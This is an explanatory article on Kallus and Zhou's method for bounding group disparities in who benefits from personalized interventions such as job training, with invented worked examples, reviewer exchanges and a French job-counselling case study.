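# Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou on assessing the disparate impact of personalized interventions

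## What the paper measures, and why data alone cannot reveal it

A personalized intervention is a service, such as job training or a place in supported housing, that an agency gives to some people and not others based on predictions of how much each would benefit. *Assessing Disparate Impact of Personalized Interventions*, by Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou, is about how to check whether the rules for choosing recipients are fair across groups. The paper appeared in December 2019 at NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference. Kallus and Zhou were both at Cornell University, where Zhou worked with Kallus and earned her doctorate. She is now an assistant professor at the University of Southern California, with an applied interest in automated decisions in the public sector. Kallus is an associate professor at Cornell's New York City campus and a research director at Netflix, according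 to his Stanford Data Science profile.

The paper grew out of a debate about risk scores. Public agencies were using predictions to decide whom to detain before trial or which families to investigate. Critics said the same predictions would do more good if agencies used them to direct help, such as services that keep a defendant from reoffending or childcare for a family under strain. But help is scarce, so someone has to choose who gets it. By 2019 researchers were already estimating who gains most from summer jobs in Chicago, from malaria bednets and from different kinds of homelessness service.

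In *Allocating Interventions Based on Predicted Outcomes* (2019), Kube, Das and Fowler used the records of 7,474 households in one American metropolitan area to predict how likely each was to ask for help again within two years, depending on which of four homelessness services it received. They then reassigned the existing places week by week to minimize returns. The predicted share of households coming back fell from about 44% to 32%, but as many households ended up with a higher predicted risk as with a lower one. When the researchers added a rule that no household's risk could rise by more than five percentage points, the predicted share was 37%, so the rule removed roughly half of the gain.

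An overall improvement of that kind does not show who receives it. Kallus and Zhou ask whether, among the people who would benefit from the help, it reaches the same share of the young as of the old, or of women as of men.

### The data, the policy and the types of person

The analyst starts with records on many people, usually from a randomized trial. Each record holds the person's features X, such as schooling and work history; the person's group A, which the analyst wants to compare with other groups; a treatment T, which equals 1 if the person got the training and 0 if not; and an outcome Y, which equals 1 if the result was good, here if the person found a job.

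The policy under audit, Z, is distinct from T. It assigns a 1 (train) or a 0 (don't) to each combination of X and A, or to each value of X alone. One reviewer, in a report published by NeurIPS (2019), missed this distinction and asked what a method built on randomized trials had to do with personalization. Kallus and Zhou explained in their NeurIPS author response that analysts use the trial to learn who benefits, which requires some randomness in how treatment was assigned. The personalized rule comes afterwards, and the audit concerns what that rule would do.

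Each person has two potential outcomes: Y(1), what would happen with the training, and Y(0), what would happen without it. The record contains only the outcome under the treatment the person received, so Y = Y(T). This notation also assumes that one person's training does not affect anyone else's outcome. That assumption can fail in a labour market, where a trainee may take a job that another applicant would have got. Kallus and Zhou told their reviewers that they do not address this kind of interference.

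With two potential outcomes that each take two values, there are four possible combinations:

| Without training, Y(0) | With training, Y(1) | Type | Share among people with the same X and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| no job | job | responder | p₀₁ |
| job | no job | anti-responder | p₁₀ |
| job | job | non-responder | p₁₁ |
| no job | no job | non-responder | p₀₀ |

The four shares add up to one. Nobody's type can be observed, because that would require seeing both of the person's outcomes. A trainee who finds a job may be a responder, or may be someone who would have found one without the training.

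What an analyst can learn depends on ignorability, the assumption that among people with the same X and A, treatment was independent of the potential outcomes. A randomized trial guarantees this by design, but it may not hold in records of ordinary practice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that Zhou co-wrote, gives the example of a judge or care worker who decides partly on a person's demeanour, which no database records. The analyst also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of person had some chance of getting the training and some chance of not getting it. Under these conditions, the outcomes of trained people with given features are representative of how all people with those features would do with training, and the outcomes of untrained people are representative of how they would all do without it.

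The difference between the two samples is the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE:

τ = P(Y=1 | T=1, X, A) − P(Y=1 | T=0, X, A) = p₀₁ − p₁₀

The second equality holds because the share in work with training is p₀₁ + p₁₁ and the share in work without it is p₁₀ + p₁₁. Subtracting one from the other cancels p₁₁, the share who would work either way, so τ is the share whom training helps minus the share whom it harms. A CATE of 10 percentage points could therefore come from a programme that helps one person in ten and harms nobody, or from one that helps four in ten and harms three.

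Suppose a planner has a limited budget, every place costs the same, and the aim is to get as many people as possible into work. Giving a place to someone with features x adds τ(x) jobs on average, so only τ matters in deciding who gets one. Moving a place from someone with a lower τ to someone with a higher τ raises the total, so the best policy treats everyone whose CATE, τ(x), is at least a threshold θ set by the budget. If there is money for 20% of the population, θ is the 80th percentile of τ. Kallus and Zhou stressed to their reviewers that realistic budgets lead to policies of this form, though their audit works for any Z.

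That generality is useful because many agencies rank people by need instead. Liu and colleagues describe an American scheme that assigns unemployed people to compulsory employment services if they seem likely to exhaust their benefits. They cite a study in which predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

### Two rates for each group

When a bank predicts who will repay a loan, an auditor can wait, see which borrowers repaid, and check whether the bank's model had approved good borrowers at the same rate in each group. Kallus and Zhou carry this check over to interventions. In place of "would repay" they put "is a responder", and for each group a they define

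TPR = P(Z=1 | A=a, Y(1) > Y(0))

TNR = P(Z=0 | A=a, Y(1) ≤ Y(0))

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of the group's responders who receive the training under the policy. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of the group's other members who do not receive it.

A gap in TPR means that people who would have found a job because of the training are left out of it more often in one group than in the other. Kallus and Zhou consider this the more worrying of the two gaps for programmes that provide a benefit.

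A gap in TNR is harder to interpret. A low TNR means that the agency trains many of the people who would not gain from the programme by its own measure. They may still benefit in other ways, such as by finding a job after the agency has stopped tracking outcomes, or by enjoying the learning. Kallus and Zhou use the term "disparate benefit of the doubt" for the case where one group gets more of these extra places, at public expense, while responders in other groups are left untrained.

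However, that reading fits only some of the people in the TNR's denominator. The condition Y(1) ≤ Y(0) covers both non-responders, for whom training changes nothing, and anti-responders, who end up without a job because of it. The TNR counts training either one as the same mistake, although training a non-responder only wastes a place. A group with a low TNR could therefore be getting too many harmless courses or too many harmful ones, and we can't tell which from the TNR alone. The ambiguity disappears only if there are no anti-responders, an assumption known as monotonicity.

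### Why no data set fixes these rates

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observable data is compatible with only one value of it. A lack of identifiability is a worse problem than a small sample, because collecting more of the same data does not fix it. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives a simple example from web design. Half of the users shown the old version of a page click on it, and so do half of those shown the new version. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have won over every user who would not have clicked on the old version and put off every user who would have. The data would have the same distribution in both cases, however many users took part.

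Proposition 1 of the 2019 paper applies the same point to fairness by showing that TPR, TNR and the gaps in them between groups are generally not identifiable, even from a perfect trial.

A group's TPR is the number of responders the policy treats divided by the number of responders in the group. The policy depends only on recorded characteristics, so people of the same kind, meaning those with the same X and A, all get the same decision. The number of treated responders is therefore the sum of p₀₁, the share of responders among each kind of person, over the kinds the policy treats, with each kind weighted by its size. The same sum over everyone in the group gives the denominator. The TNR is computed the same way, using 1 − p₀₁ and the untreated. Both rates therefore depend on p₀₁.

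A trial lets the analyst estimate two numbers for each kind of person: the share who would be in work with training, P(Y(1)=1), and the share who would be in work without it, P(Y(0)=1). It does not show which of the people who would work with training would also work without it. Suppose two people have identical features, but one would have a job with or without training and the other would have no job in either case. If we swap their outcomes under training, the first loses a job through training and becomes an anti-responder, while the second gains one and becomes a responder. The number of people in work with training stays the same, as does the number in work without it, so every probability the trial could estimate is unchanged. But p₀₁ has gone up, and the TPR and TNR have generally changed with it. Making such swaps in only one group also changes the gap between groups.

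Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, the preprint of the paper, prove the proposition in an appendix with a minimal case: one feature with two equally common values, and a policy that treats X=1. The rates for each group are then

TPR = p₀₁(1) / (p₀₁(0) + p₀₁(1))

TNR = (1 − p₀₁(0)) / (2 − p₀₁(0) − p₀₁(1))

where the number in brackets after p₀₁ is the value of X. The argument goes through as long as the shares in work with and without training are neither 0 nor 1.

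That proviso describes the exceptions. If nobody with certain features finds work without training, then everyone among them who finds work after training is a responder, and the analyst can count them. Kallus showed in 2022 that the share of people harmed by switching everyone to a treatment is identifiable only in cases like this, where for almost every kind of person the outcome is certain under one of the two options. Because p₀₁ = τ + p₁₀ and the analyst knows τ, the share harmed among a given kind of person can be calculated from the share helped, and vice versa. There are also trivial exceptions, such as a policy that trains everybody, which has a TPR of 100% whatever the pairing.

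The swapping has limits. The number of people who are out of work because of training can't exceed the number who would have jobs without it or the number who would be out of work with it. So p₁₀ is at most the smaller of P(Y(0)=1) and P(Y(1)=0), and it can be as low as zero when τ is not negative. Adding τ to both ends of this range gives the range for p₀₁, which in turn gives a range for each rate.

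### An invented example

In this made-up example, groups A and B are equal in size, and half of each group has X=1 and half has X=0. Under the policy, everyone with X=1 receives training. The employment rates in the table come from a very large trial, and the last two columns follow from the limits on p₁₀.

| Group | Feature | In work with training | In work without | CATE | Fewest responders | Most responders |
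|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X=1 | 50% | 30% | 20 points | 20% | 50% |
| A | X=0 | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 10% | 40% |
| B | X=1 | 45% | 30% | 15 points | 15% | 45% |
| B | X=0 | 45% | 30% | 15 points | 15% | 45% |

The average benefit is 15 points in each group, so on that measure there is nothing to choose between them.

With 100 people in each row, group A's TPR is lowest when it has as few responders as possible at X=1, where the policy treats people, and as many as possible at X=0, where it does not. That means 20 responders at X=1 and 40 at X=0, so the policy treats 20 of the 60 responders, or 33%. The TPR is highest in the opposite case, with 50 responders at X=1 and 10 at X=0, when the policy treats 50 of the 60, or 83%. For group B, the same steps give 15 of 60 and 45 of 60, a range from 25% to 75%.

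The pairing in one group does not constrain the pairing in the other, so the gap, A minus B, can be as low as 33 − 75 = −42 points and as high as 83 − 25 = +58 points. However large the trial, its results are consistent with a policy that badly neglects A's responders, one that badly neglects B's, and one that treats both groups alike. The TNR has a narrower range, because most people in the example are not responders under most pairings. It can lie between 43% and 64% in A and between 39% and 61% in B, so the sign of the TNR gap is also undetermined.

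The extremes are hard to believe. For A's TPR to be as low as 33%, the training must prevent everyone at X=0 who would have found work unaided from finding it. Most people would reasonably rule that out, but they would do so based on their knowledge of job training, not on anything in the trial.

An auditor could also abandon these rates and measure something that the data do determine. The first NeurIPS reviewer, who favoured acceptance, thought it "up for debate" whether fairness should rest on metrics that even unlimited trial data cannot determine. Kallus and Zhou mention an identifiable alternative from Madras and colleagues, which compares groups by how often a policy agrees with the best policy available given the features. That best policy treats whenever the CATE is positive. In the invented example the CATE is positive in every row, so the best policy with no budget limit trains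 everybody, and the actual policy agrees with it for exactly half of A and half of B. The groups are therefore equal by this measure, whichever of the pairings above is the true one. The measure is valid for what it compares, but an auditor would learn very little from it about whether the people who need the training are getting it.

The example also shows how a gap can arise without anyone intending it. The policy ignores group membership. It has places for half the population and gives them to the people in group A with X=1, who gain 20 points, and to half of group B, where everyone gains 15 points and any half would do equally well. No rule with the same number of places, even one that uses group membership, would put more people into work.

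But X helps predict who gains more from training only in group A, not in group B. Suppose that training harms the same share of people in every row, say 10%. Then A has 30 responders at X=1 and 20 at X=0, and the policy reaches 60% of them. B has 25 at each value, and the policy reaches 50%. With any other common share, the policy still reaches more than half of the responders in A and exactly half in B. Kallus and Zhou trace such gaps to features that predict response better in one group than in another, and they call this a problem because the agency running the programme usually chooses the features.

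## Estimating the gap when nobody is harmed, and bounding it when some may be

An auditor can learn τ from a large trial. Since p₀₁ = τ + p₁₀, the only thing still missing is p₁₀, the share of anti-responders among each kind of person. Kallus and Zhou first assume this share is zero.

Monotonicity, or monotone treatment response, means that Y(1) ≥ Y(0) for every person. Training may get someone a job or make no difference, but it never keeps anyone from having one. Then p₁₀ = 0 and p₀₁ = τ. In the invented example, the trial was consistent with anywhere from 20 to 50 responders among every hundred people in group A with X=1. Under monotonicity there are exactly 20, the same as the CATE.

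Twenty is also the smallest number that the trial allows. Tian and Pearl (2013; first published in 2000) showed in *Probabilities of Causation* that without monotonicity, the difference in outcomes is only a lower limit on the share of people who respond. Assuming monotonicity therefore gives the lowest possible count of responders for every kind of person. This lowers the count both among the people the policy treats and among those it leaves out, so the TPR does not end up at an extreme.

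### The formulas under monotonicity

Proposition 2 of the 2019 paper replaces the unknown share of responders with τ. Writing E for an average among the people described after the bar, the rates for group a are

TPR = E[τ | A=a, Z=1] × P(Z=1 | A=a) / E[τ | A=a]

TNR = E[1−τ | A=a, Z=0] × P(Z=0 | A=a) / E[1−τ | A=a]

The numerator of the TPR is the average effect among the people the policy treats, multiplied by the share of the group it treats. This product equals the share of the group who are responders and get the training. The denominator is the share of the group who are responders. Similarly, the TNR is the share of the group who are not responders and don't get the training, divided by the share who are not responders.

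In the invented example, the policy treats half of group A. The average effect among those treated is 20 points, so 10 in every hundred members of the group are responders who get a place. The average effect in the whole group is 15 points, so 15 in every hundred are responders, and the policy reaches 67% of them. In group B the average effect is 15 points throughout, so treating half the group reaches 50% of its responders. The gap between the groups is 17 points. Their TNRs are 53% and 50%, which differ by only 3 points.

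An auditor can estimate the rates from real data by fitting a model of τ, noting what the policy would decide for each person in the sample, and taking the averages. The published version of the paper adds a more flexible method. Each average in the formulas comes from the average treatment effect in a subgroup, such as the members of group a whom the policy would treat, so the auditor can use any established method for estimating average effects. If the trial assigned training by coin flip, the auditor can compare the employment rates of trained and untrained people within that subgroup, without modeling individual effects. For other data, Kallus and Zhou suggest doubly robust estimators, which combine a model of outcomes with a model of who received treatment and are accurate in large samples if either model is right.

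The auditor should use data from people whose records were not used to build the policy. Otherwise, lucky results in the data will have influenced whom the policy treats, and the estimated effect among those people will tend to be too high.

The equality between τ and the share of responders was not new. Tian and Pearl had derived it for a whole population, and Kallus used it for people with given features in a 2019 ICML paper, *Classifying Treatment Responders Under Causal Effect Monotonicity*, to predict which individuals are responders. The formula in that paper has τ/2 instead of τ because it codes outcomes as −1 and +1, which makes a responder's effect 2. One NeurIPS reviewer of Kallus and Zhou called Proposition 2 "straightforward" and found the insight in previous work, but thought it useful to have expressions for the two rates. Another reviewer said that similar results existed in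 other settings and that the context was new. Both comments seem fair, since the formulas follow from the equality in a few lines.

In the ICML paper, Kallus also considered what happens if monotonicity fails. He showed that training a classifier by his method to identify responders would still amount to seeking the policy with the best outcomes after subtracting a fixed cost for each person treated, because choosing recipients requires only τ.

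Without monotonicity, the TPR formula still gives the share of a group's possible net gain in jobs (the gain from training everyone in it) that the policy secures. For group A that share is 67%, however the outcomes are paired. An auditor who only wants to compare net gains therefore doesn't need the assumption. But if the concern is whether individual people who would benefit are missing out, the auditor needs the share of responders who get the training, and the formula gives that only if monotonicity holds.

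### What data can say about the assumption

Kallus and Zhou describe monotonicity as "not actually testable", but data can show that it is false. If nobody is harmed, τ equals the share of responders, which can't be negative, so monotonicity is false if the CATE is negative for even one kind of person. Data can never confirm monotonicity, because a CATE that is positive everywhere could still be the net result of many people helped and some harmed. In the ICML paper, Kallus wrote that the assumption "may not be testable", but also that it implies τ ≥ 0, a restriction that other researchers had used to improve their estimates of τ.

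In his 2022 paper on harm, Kallus used negative effects to set a lower bound on the share of people harmed by treating everyone. The bound is the average of max(0, −τ), which equals the size of the effect where it is negative and zero elsewhere. If training lowers employment by 4 percentage points among a tenth of the population and raises it among everyone else, it harms at least 0.4% of people, even though the overall effect may be positive. Recording more features makes this kind of harm easier to find, because a small subgroup that does badly is no longer averaged together with people who do well. Kallus applied the method to French job-seekers and found some harm.

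An analyst who estimates the CATE for many kinds of people should expect a few negative estimates by chance, even if the training harms nobody. Refuting the assumption that nobody is harmed therefore requires a negative estimate too large to attribute to sampling error.

Tian and Pearl offer another check of monotonicity, which compares a trial with records of ordinary practice. Under monotonicity, everyone who would work without training would also work with it, so when people choose for themselves whether to train, the share in work must lie between the two rates from the trial. If a trial shows that 40% would work without training and 45% with it, but only 35% work when people choose for themselves, then some of those who chose training are out of work but would have worked without it, although the average effect is positive. This holds only if the trial and the records describe the same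 population. Tian and Pearl note that someone who is certain of monotonicity can instead use the check to test whether the populations match.

If the data pass both checks, we can learn very little more from them. In *Testing Monotonicity in a Finite Population*, Chen, Roth and Spiess (2025) studied the looser condition that the treatment does not help some people while harming others. In a large population, no experimental result with a yes-or-no outcome can contradict that condition, but they found a technical exception when the question is only about the people who took part.

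Suppose an experimenter treats one of two participants, chosen at random. If one participant always works and the other never does, exactly one will be in work, whoever is treated. If one is a responder and the other an anti-responder, either both will be in work or neither will. Repeating the random assignment many times with the same two people would distinguish these cases.

In practice, an experiment assigns its participants only once. Chen and colleagues calculated that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects a real violation at most 12.6% of the time, on average over violations similar to any given one. With 100 participants, including at least five responders and at least five anti-responders, the detection rate is at most 5.06%, hardly better than the false-alarm rate. An auditor who sees positive effects everywhere will have to judge from knowledge of the programme whether it harms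 anyone.

### Allowing for some harm

Proposition 3 replaces τ with τ + p₁₀ in the formulas of Proposition 2, so that they hold with or without monotonicity. An auditor can't use the new formulas directly, because p₁₀ is unknown, but can calculate the rates for every value of p₁₀ that seems possible.

Kallus and Zhou therefore introduce a cap, B, and assume that p₁₀ ≤ B for every kind of person. Setting B=0 restores monotonicity, and setting B=1 adds no assumption. The trial data also limit p₁₀, so the effective cap for each kind of person is the smallest of B, the share who would work without training, and the share who would be out of work with it.

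For one group, let r₁ be the share that the policy treats and r₀ the share it leaves out. Let τ₁ and τ₀ be the average CATEs in those two parts of the group, and h₁ and h₀ the averages of the effective cap. Proposition 5 then gives the ends of the two ranges:

Highest TPR = (τ₁ + h₁)r₁ / [(τ₁ + h₁)r₁ + τ₀r₀]

Lowest TPR = τ₁r₁ / [τ₁r₁ + (τ₀ + h₀)r₀]

Highest TNR = (1 − τ₀)r₀ / [(1 − τ₀)r₀ + (1 − τ₁ − h₁)r₁]

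Lowest TNR = (1 − τ₀ − h₀)r₀ / [(1 − τ₀ − h₀)r₀ + (1 − τ₁)r₁]

The TPR and TNR are both highest when there are as many anti-responders as the cap allows among the people the policy treats and none among the rest. Both are lowest in the reverse case. Because τ is fixed, every extra anti-responder comes with an extra responder of the same kind, as in the earlier swap of outcomes. Among treated people, this means the policy treats one more responder, which raises the TPR, and one fewer non-responder, which raises the TNR. Among untreated people, the same change leaves one more responder and one fewer non-responder untreated, so both rates fall.

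The anti-responders whom the policy treats lose a job because of it. So a group's rates are highest when the policy does the most harm to that group, and lowest when it harms nobody because all the anti-responders are among those it doesn't treat. A TPR near the top of its range is good news about the responders, but it doesn't show that the policy is good for the group as a whole.

The cap applies to each group separately, so the smallest possible gap is group A's lowest TPR minus group B's highest, and the largest is group A's highest minus group B's lowest. In the invented example, with the cap B at 5%, group A's TPR is between 20 / (20 + 15), or 57%, and 25 / (25 + 10), or 71%. Group B's is between 15 / (15 + 20), or 43%, and 20 / (20 + 15), or 57%. The gap can therefore be anything from 0 to 29 points. The table shows the results for other values of the cap.

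| Cap on harm (B) | TPR, group A | TPR, group B | TPR gap, in points | TNR gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 50% | 17 | 3 |
| 2% | 63–69% | 47–53% | 9 to 22 | 2 to 4 |
| 5% | 57–71% | 43–57% | 0 to 29 | 0 to 6 |
| 10% | 50–75% | 38–63% | −13 to 38 | −3 to 9 |
| 30% or more | 33–83% | 25–75% | −42 to 58 | −18 to 25 |

If B is below 5%, the policy certainly reaches a larger share of responders in group A than in group B. If B is 5% or more, the policy may not. Only 30% of people in each row would be in work without training, so once B reaches 30% it no longer narrows the ranges, which are then the ones that follow from the trial alone.

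An analyst may prefer a different restriction, such as a cap on the average share harmed across a group. If the restriction is linear and applies to each group separately, Proposition 4 turns the search for the largest or smallest gap into a linear programme, a standard type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. A measure that combines TPR and TNR also requires a search over one additional number per group.

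The ranges in Proposition 5 are sharp only if the CATE is nowhere negative, although Kallus and Zhou present them as sharp without that condition. A range is sharp if every value in it is possible given the data and the cap. The formulas let the share of anti-responders fall to zero, but where τ is −3 points, at least 3% of people must be anti-responders. Setting their share to zero there would imply that −3% of people are responders. The range then includes impossible values, and the highest TPR exceeds 100% if the average effect among the people left out is negative. Replacing negative values of τ with zero wherever a formula assumes as little harm as possible fixes this. The analyst should also reject any B below 3% in such a case, since it is inconsistent with the data.

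### Choosing the cap

The reviewer who called Proposition 2 straightforward thought the bounds were "quite novel" but doubted that they were practical. The reviewer asked how an analyst should choose the limits on p₁₀, and whether there is any way to estimate how badly monotonicity fails. Kallus and Zhou replied that this is not identifiable either without additional data such as negative controls, which are comparisons where the treatment should have no effect. They suggested basing B on the estimated effects of similar programmes or on knowledge of how the programme works.

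Estimates from similar programmes are of limited use for setting B, because they are usually averages, which do not separate the people helped from the people harmed. They can show that B must be at least a certain size if they include a subgroup that did worse with the treatment. But they can't show that a small B is safe, so an analyst has to judge that from knowledge of what the programme does to people.

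Kallus and Zhou's other answer was that analysts usually don't need to pick a value for B. They can ask how large B would have to be to overturn the conclusion, and then whether harm on that scale is realistic. For example, if B would have to be 5%, and it isn't believable that job training leaves 5% of people without a job they would otherwise have had, the conclusion stands. This approach is better because it leaves a single question that people who know the programme can debate.

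Duarte (2026) has since made it part of a more general method in *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*. He objects to treating an assumption as either defensible or not, and instead calculates how conclusions change as the share of the population that may violate it grows. He defines a "robustness value" as the smallest share at which the data no longer determine whether an effect is positive or negative. Besides monotonicity, the method covers several other assumptions, including that no unrecorded factor influenced both treatment and outcome.

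Duarte, however, caps the share of the whole population that is harmed, while B caps the share among each kind of person, so the two figures can be quite different. In the invented example, the TPR gap closes at B=5% when training would harm 5% of people in only two of the four rows: those in group A whom the policy leaves out, and those in group B whom it treats. Because the rows are equal in size, that is 2.5% of everyone. Without a limit on each row, harming 2.4% of everyone is enough to close the gap, with most of the harm in group A. Anyone who reads "5%" as a share of the population, as the authors do in their reply, would think the conclusion about twice as secure as it is.

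However, harm removes group A's lead only if it is concentrated in certain rows. If harm is equally common in every row, as in the earlier 10% case, group A stays ahead. To dismiss the gap, one would need a reason to think that training harms different kinds of people in the two groups.

The amount of harm needed to make the sign of the gap uncertain also depends on how effective the programme is. If all the effects in the example were a tenth as large, they would be 2 points and 1 point in group A, and 1.5 points throughout group B. The TPRs under monotonicity would still be 67% and 50%. But the ranges depend on the size of the harm bound B relative to τ, and the sign of the gap would now be certain only for a bound below 0.5%. An auditor would have to be confident that the training leaves fewer than one person in 200 without a job they would otherwise have had.

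## The French job-training case study, and a later test of its assumption

The 2019 paper includes a case study of a real programme whose average effect is about as small as those in the last example. Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Marc Gurgand studied a large trial in France that randomly assigned job-seekers to the standard service, a programme run by a public provider, or one run by a private provider. Their 2014 article, *Private and Public Provision of Counseling to Job Seekers*, was about how to design contracts for such services. Kallus and Zhou call the programmes job training, although they provided counselling.

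Kallus and Zhou compared the public programme with the standard service, using a part of the trial with about 7,950 participants, 3,385 of them in the public programme. The programme raised the share of people with a good outcome by 2.3 percentage points, a small but statistically significant increase. If it harmed nobody, only about 180 of the 7,950 were responders.

### How Kallus and Zhou analysed the trial

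Kallus and Zhou define the treatment as assignment to the programme, whether or not the person took part, because an agency can offer someone a place but can't make them use it. A responder is then someone who gets the good outcome only if offered a place. Someone who would ignore the offer counts as a non-responder, however much the counselling would have helped, so a group that takes up fewer offers will tend to have fewer responders.

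The chance of assignment also differed between regions, which Kallus and Zhou ignored for simplicity. If the chance was higher where jobs were plentiful, some of the regional advantage could look like an effect of the programme. They kept region as a feature, which should limit the error.

The other features include education, previous salary, years of experience, reason for unemployment, wage target and number of children. Kallus and Zhou dropped some features that an agency would probably avoid for fairness reasons, and their list does not contain age, gender or nationality. An auditor should include group membership when estimating effects, even if the policy ignores it. A model without it gives a younger and an older person with the same record the same estimated effect, so it misses any difference in how well the programme works for them.

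Kallus and Zhou estimated the CATE with a causal forest, which grows many decision trees. Each tree sorts people by their features into small sets, choosing the divisions so that the treatment effect differs between sets. The forest estimates the effect for a given person by comparing treated and untreated people who often land in the same set as that person. Kallus and Zhou fitted the forest on a random half of the sample, calculated the rates for each group on the other half, and averaged the results over 50 random splits.

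Averaging over splits reduces the randomness from dividing the sample, but not the sampling error, because every split uses the same participants. If the training harms no one, each half contains only about 90 responders. In a group with 45 of them, a 10-point difference in TPR amounts to four or five people, and nobody can observe who they are. The shaded bands in the paper's plots show only the effect of allowing for harm, so they leave out sampling error.

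### Three ways to plot the gaps

In the case study, Kallus and Zhou consider policies that treat people whose estimated effect is at least θ. They vary θ from a value so low that everyone gets a place to one so high that nobody does, rather than fixing a budget.

A disparity curve plots the gap in TPR or TNR between two groups as θ changes. It is a single line when B=0 and, for larger B, a band between the lowest and highest possible gap. The plots use a different shade for each B. The gap is zero at both ends, because a policy that treats everyone or no one has the same rates in every group. The direction of the gap is certain for a given B wherever that band lies entirely above or below zero.

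The second plot is the ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve, a standard way of judging risk scores. Each threshold gives one point, with the group's TPR on the vertical axis and its false positive rate on the horizontal axis. The false positive rate is 1 − TNR, the share of people other than responders who get a place. A lottery would produce the diagonal, and a curve above it means that the ranking finds responders better than a lottery would.

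Allowing for harm turns this curve into a band as well. The band's edges are easy to calculate because, by the formulas in the previous section, a group's TPR and TNR are highest together and lowest together. But an edge may not be a possible ROC curve for the group, because each point on the upper edge assumes that the anti-responders are among the people treated at that threshold. Different thresholds treat different people, so these assumptions may conflict.

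Two groups can have identical ROC curves and still fare differently, because the same threshold may put them at different points on the curve. The third plot, the xROC curve, avoids this by plotting one group's TPR against the other group's false positive rate at the same threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen responder from the first group ranks above a randomly chosen non-responder from the second. Kallus and Zhou had proposed this measure for risk scores in another NeurIPS paper that year. The measure is useful when there is no single threshold to audit, such as when several offices with different budgets share one set of scores, or when caseworkers use the scores as advice.

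In the invented example from earlier, under monotonicity, two thirds of group A's responders have an effect of 20 points and one third have an effect of 10, while everyone in group B has an effect of 15. A non-responder from B therefore ranks above a responder from A 33% of the time. Of A's 170 non-responders, 80 have the 20-point effect, so a non-responder from A ranks above a responder from B 47% of the time. Ranking mistakes therefore favour group A more often than group B.

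### The gaps by nationality, gender and age

Kallus and Zhou found little or no TPR gap between French and non-French job-seekers, or between women and others. The age gap was larger, with responders over 26 up to 10 percentage points less likely to get a place than younger responders. They write that this disparity "appears to hold" when they allow for harm. The xROC curves also showed a disparity by age, since a young non-responder was clearly more likely to rank above an older responder than an older non-responder was to rank above a young responder. They concluded that the policy could have a significant adverse impact on older people.

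The TNRs may differ significantly by nationality, gender and age. For example, among non-responders, women were less likely than others to get a place.

The TPR bands were wide because responders are rare. A cap of B=5% allows up to five people in every hundred to be harmed, more than twice the net gain of 2.3. To see what this does, suppose that everyone has an effect of 2.3 points and that the policy treats half of a group. The formulas then give these ranges:

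| Cap on harm (B) | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 41–59% | 49.7–50.3% |
| 5% | 24–76% | 48.7–51.3% |

With B=5%, up to 7.3% of people could be responders instead of 2.3%, so the TPR depends heavily on whether the policy treats the extra responders. The TNR hardly changes, because at least 92.7% of people are not responders.

For the same reason, an auditor learns little from the TNR that a simple count would not show. When 97.7% of a group are non-responders, the group's TNR is within 2.3 points of the share of the group that the policy leaves out. So the gender finding essentially means that the policy gives places to a smaller share of women than of men. Similarly, because almost all young people are non-responders, the xROC result is close to a finding that young people in general tend to rank above older responders.

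In a programme like this, a small rate of harm could make the direction of a 10-point TPR gap uncertain. If both age groups had an average effect of 2.3 points and the policy treated half of each, a cap of 0.46% on the share of people harmed, or about one in 220, would be enough.

One reviewer of Kallus and Zhou's paper thought the ROC and xROC figure had too many curves and was hard to interpret, and suspected that the bands were too pessimistic to add any insight. The reviewer also considered a single data set limited evidence. Kallus and Zhou promised to show the overlapping curves separately in an appendix. They replied that readers should avoid hasty conclusions where the bands are wide and can draw firm ones where they are narrow, and that the case study had both kinds. The reviewer was satisfied with the reply but did not raise the paper's score.

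The pessimism is justified because the effect is so small. Kallus and Zhou explained that they used a single data set because few public ones were large enough, recorded protected groups convincingly, had a yes-or-no outcome and came from a setting where monotonicity was plausible. They introduced the French trial for those reasons.

### Later evidence that the programme harmed some people

In his 2022 paper on harm, Kallus used the same trial to ask what share of people a change of programme would leave worse off, which he called the fraction negatively affected (FNA). He noted that the 2019 paper had set this question aside by "assuming an a priori known bound on FNA", which he considered appropriate for that paper's purpose.

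The data limit p₁₀, the share harmed among each kind of person, from both sides. Averaging these limits over everyone gives the sharp bounds for treating the whole population:

Lowest FNA = E[max(0, −τ)]

Highest FNA = E[min(P(Y(0)=1 | X), P(Y(1)=0 | X))]

The range narrows as the recorded features become better at predicting outcomes. In Kallus's simulation it shrank from 0–50% to exactly 25%.

Averaging only the negative estimates of τ would overestimate the lower bound, because it would count chance results as harm. To avoid this, Kallus estimates τ on one part of the sample and uses the estimates only to pick out people in the rest who seem to do worse with the treatment. He then makes a new estimate of the average effect among those people. He repeats this, switching the parts, until he has covered the whole sample.

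If the first step selects the wrong people, the second will on average find less harm than the true lower bound, because some of those people benefit. Poor estimates of τ therefore lead to understating harm rather than finding harm that isn't there. The second step also uses a doubly robust estimator, and in a randomized trial the analyst knows the probability of assignment. Kallus could therefore use simple linear regressions for the rest without risking a false finding from a badly specified model.

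In the French trial, the lower bound on harm without any features was zero for moving people from the standard service to either programme, and for moving them from the private programme to the public one. With features, all three lower bounds and the lower ends of their confidence intervals were above zero. Each of these changes helps people on average but would also leave some people without a job they would otherwise have had.

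The outcome in Kallus's analysis was re-employment within six months. This deadline makes it more plausible that counselling could harm some people, because even a short delay in finding work can count as harm. Someone busy with appointments may apply for fewer jobs at first and find work in the seventh month instead of the fifth.

Kallus and Zhou do not name the outcome in their case study, though they mention employment within six months as an example of what an agency might want. If they used the same outcome as Kallus's later test, monotonicity is false in the data set they chose partly because the assumption seemed plausible there. Kallus used every pre-treatment characteristic from a table in the original article, while the 2019 analysis dropped some. This difference does not affect whether monotonicity holds, because the assumption is about individuals, however an analyst groups them.

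The results for B=0 would then depend on a false assumption, and only the bands for larger values of B could contain the true gaps. Kallus's lower bound also gives a minimum for B, because the share harmed among at least one kind of person must be at least as high as the share harmed in the whole population.

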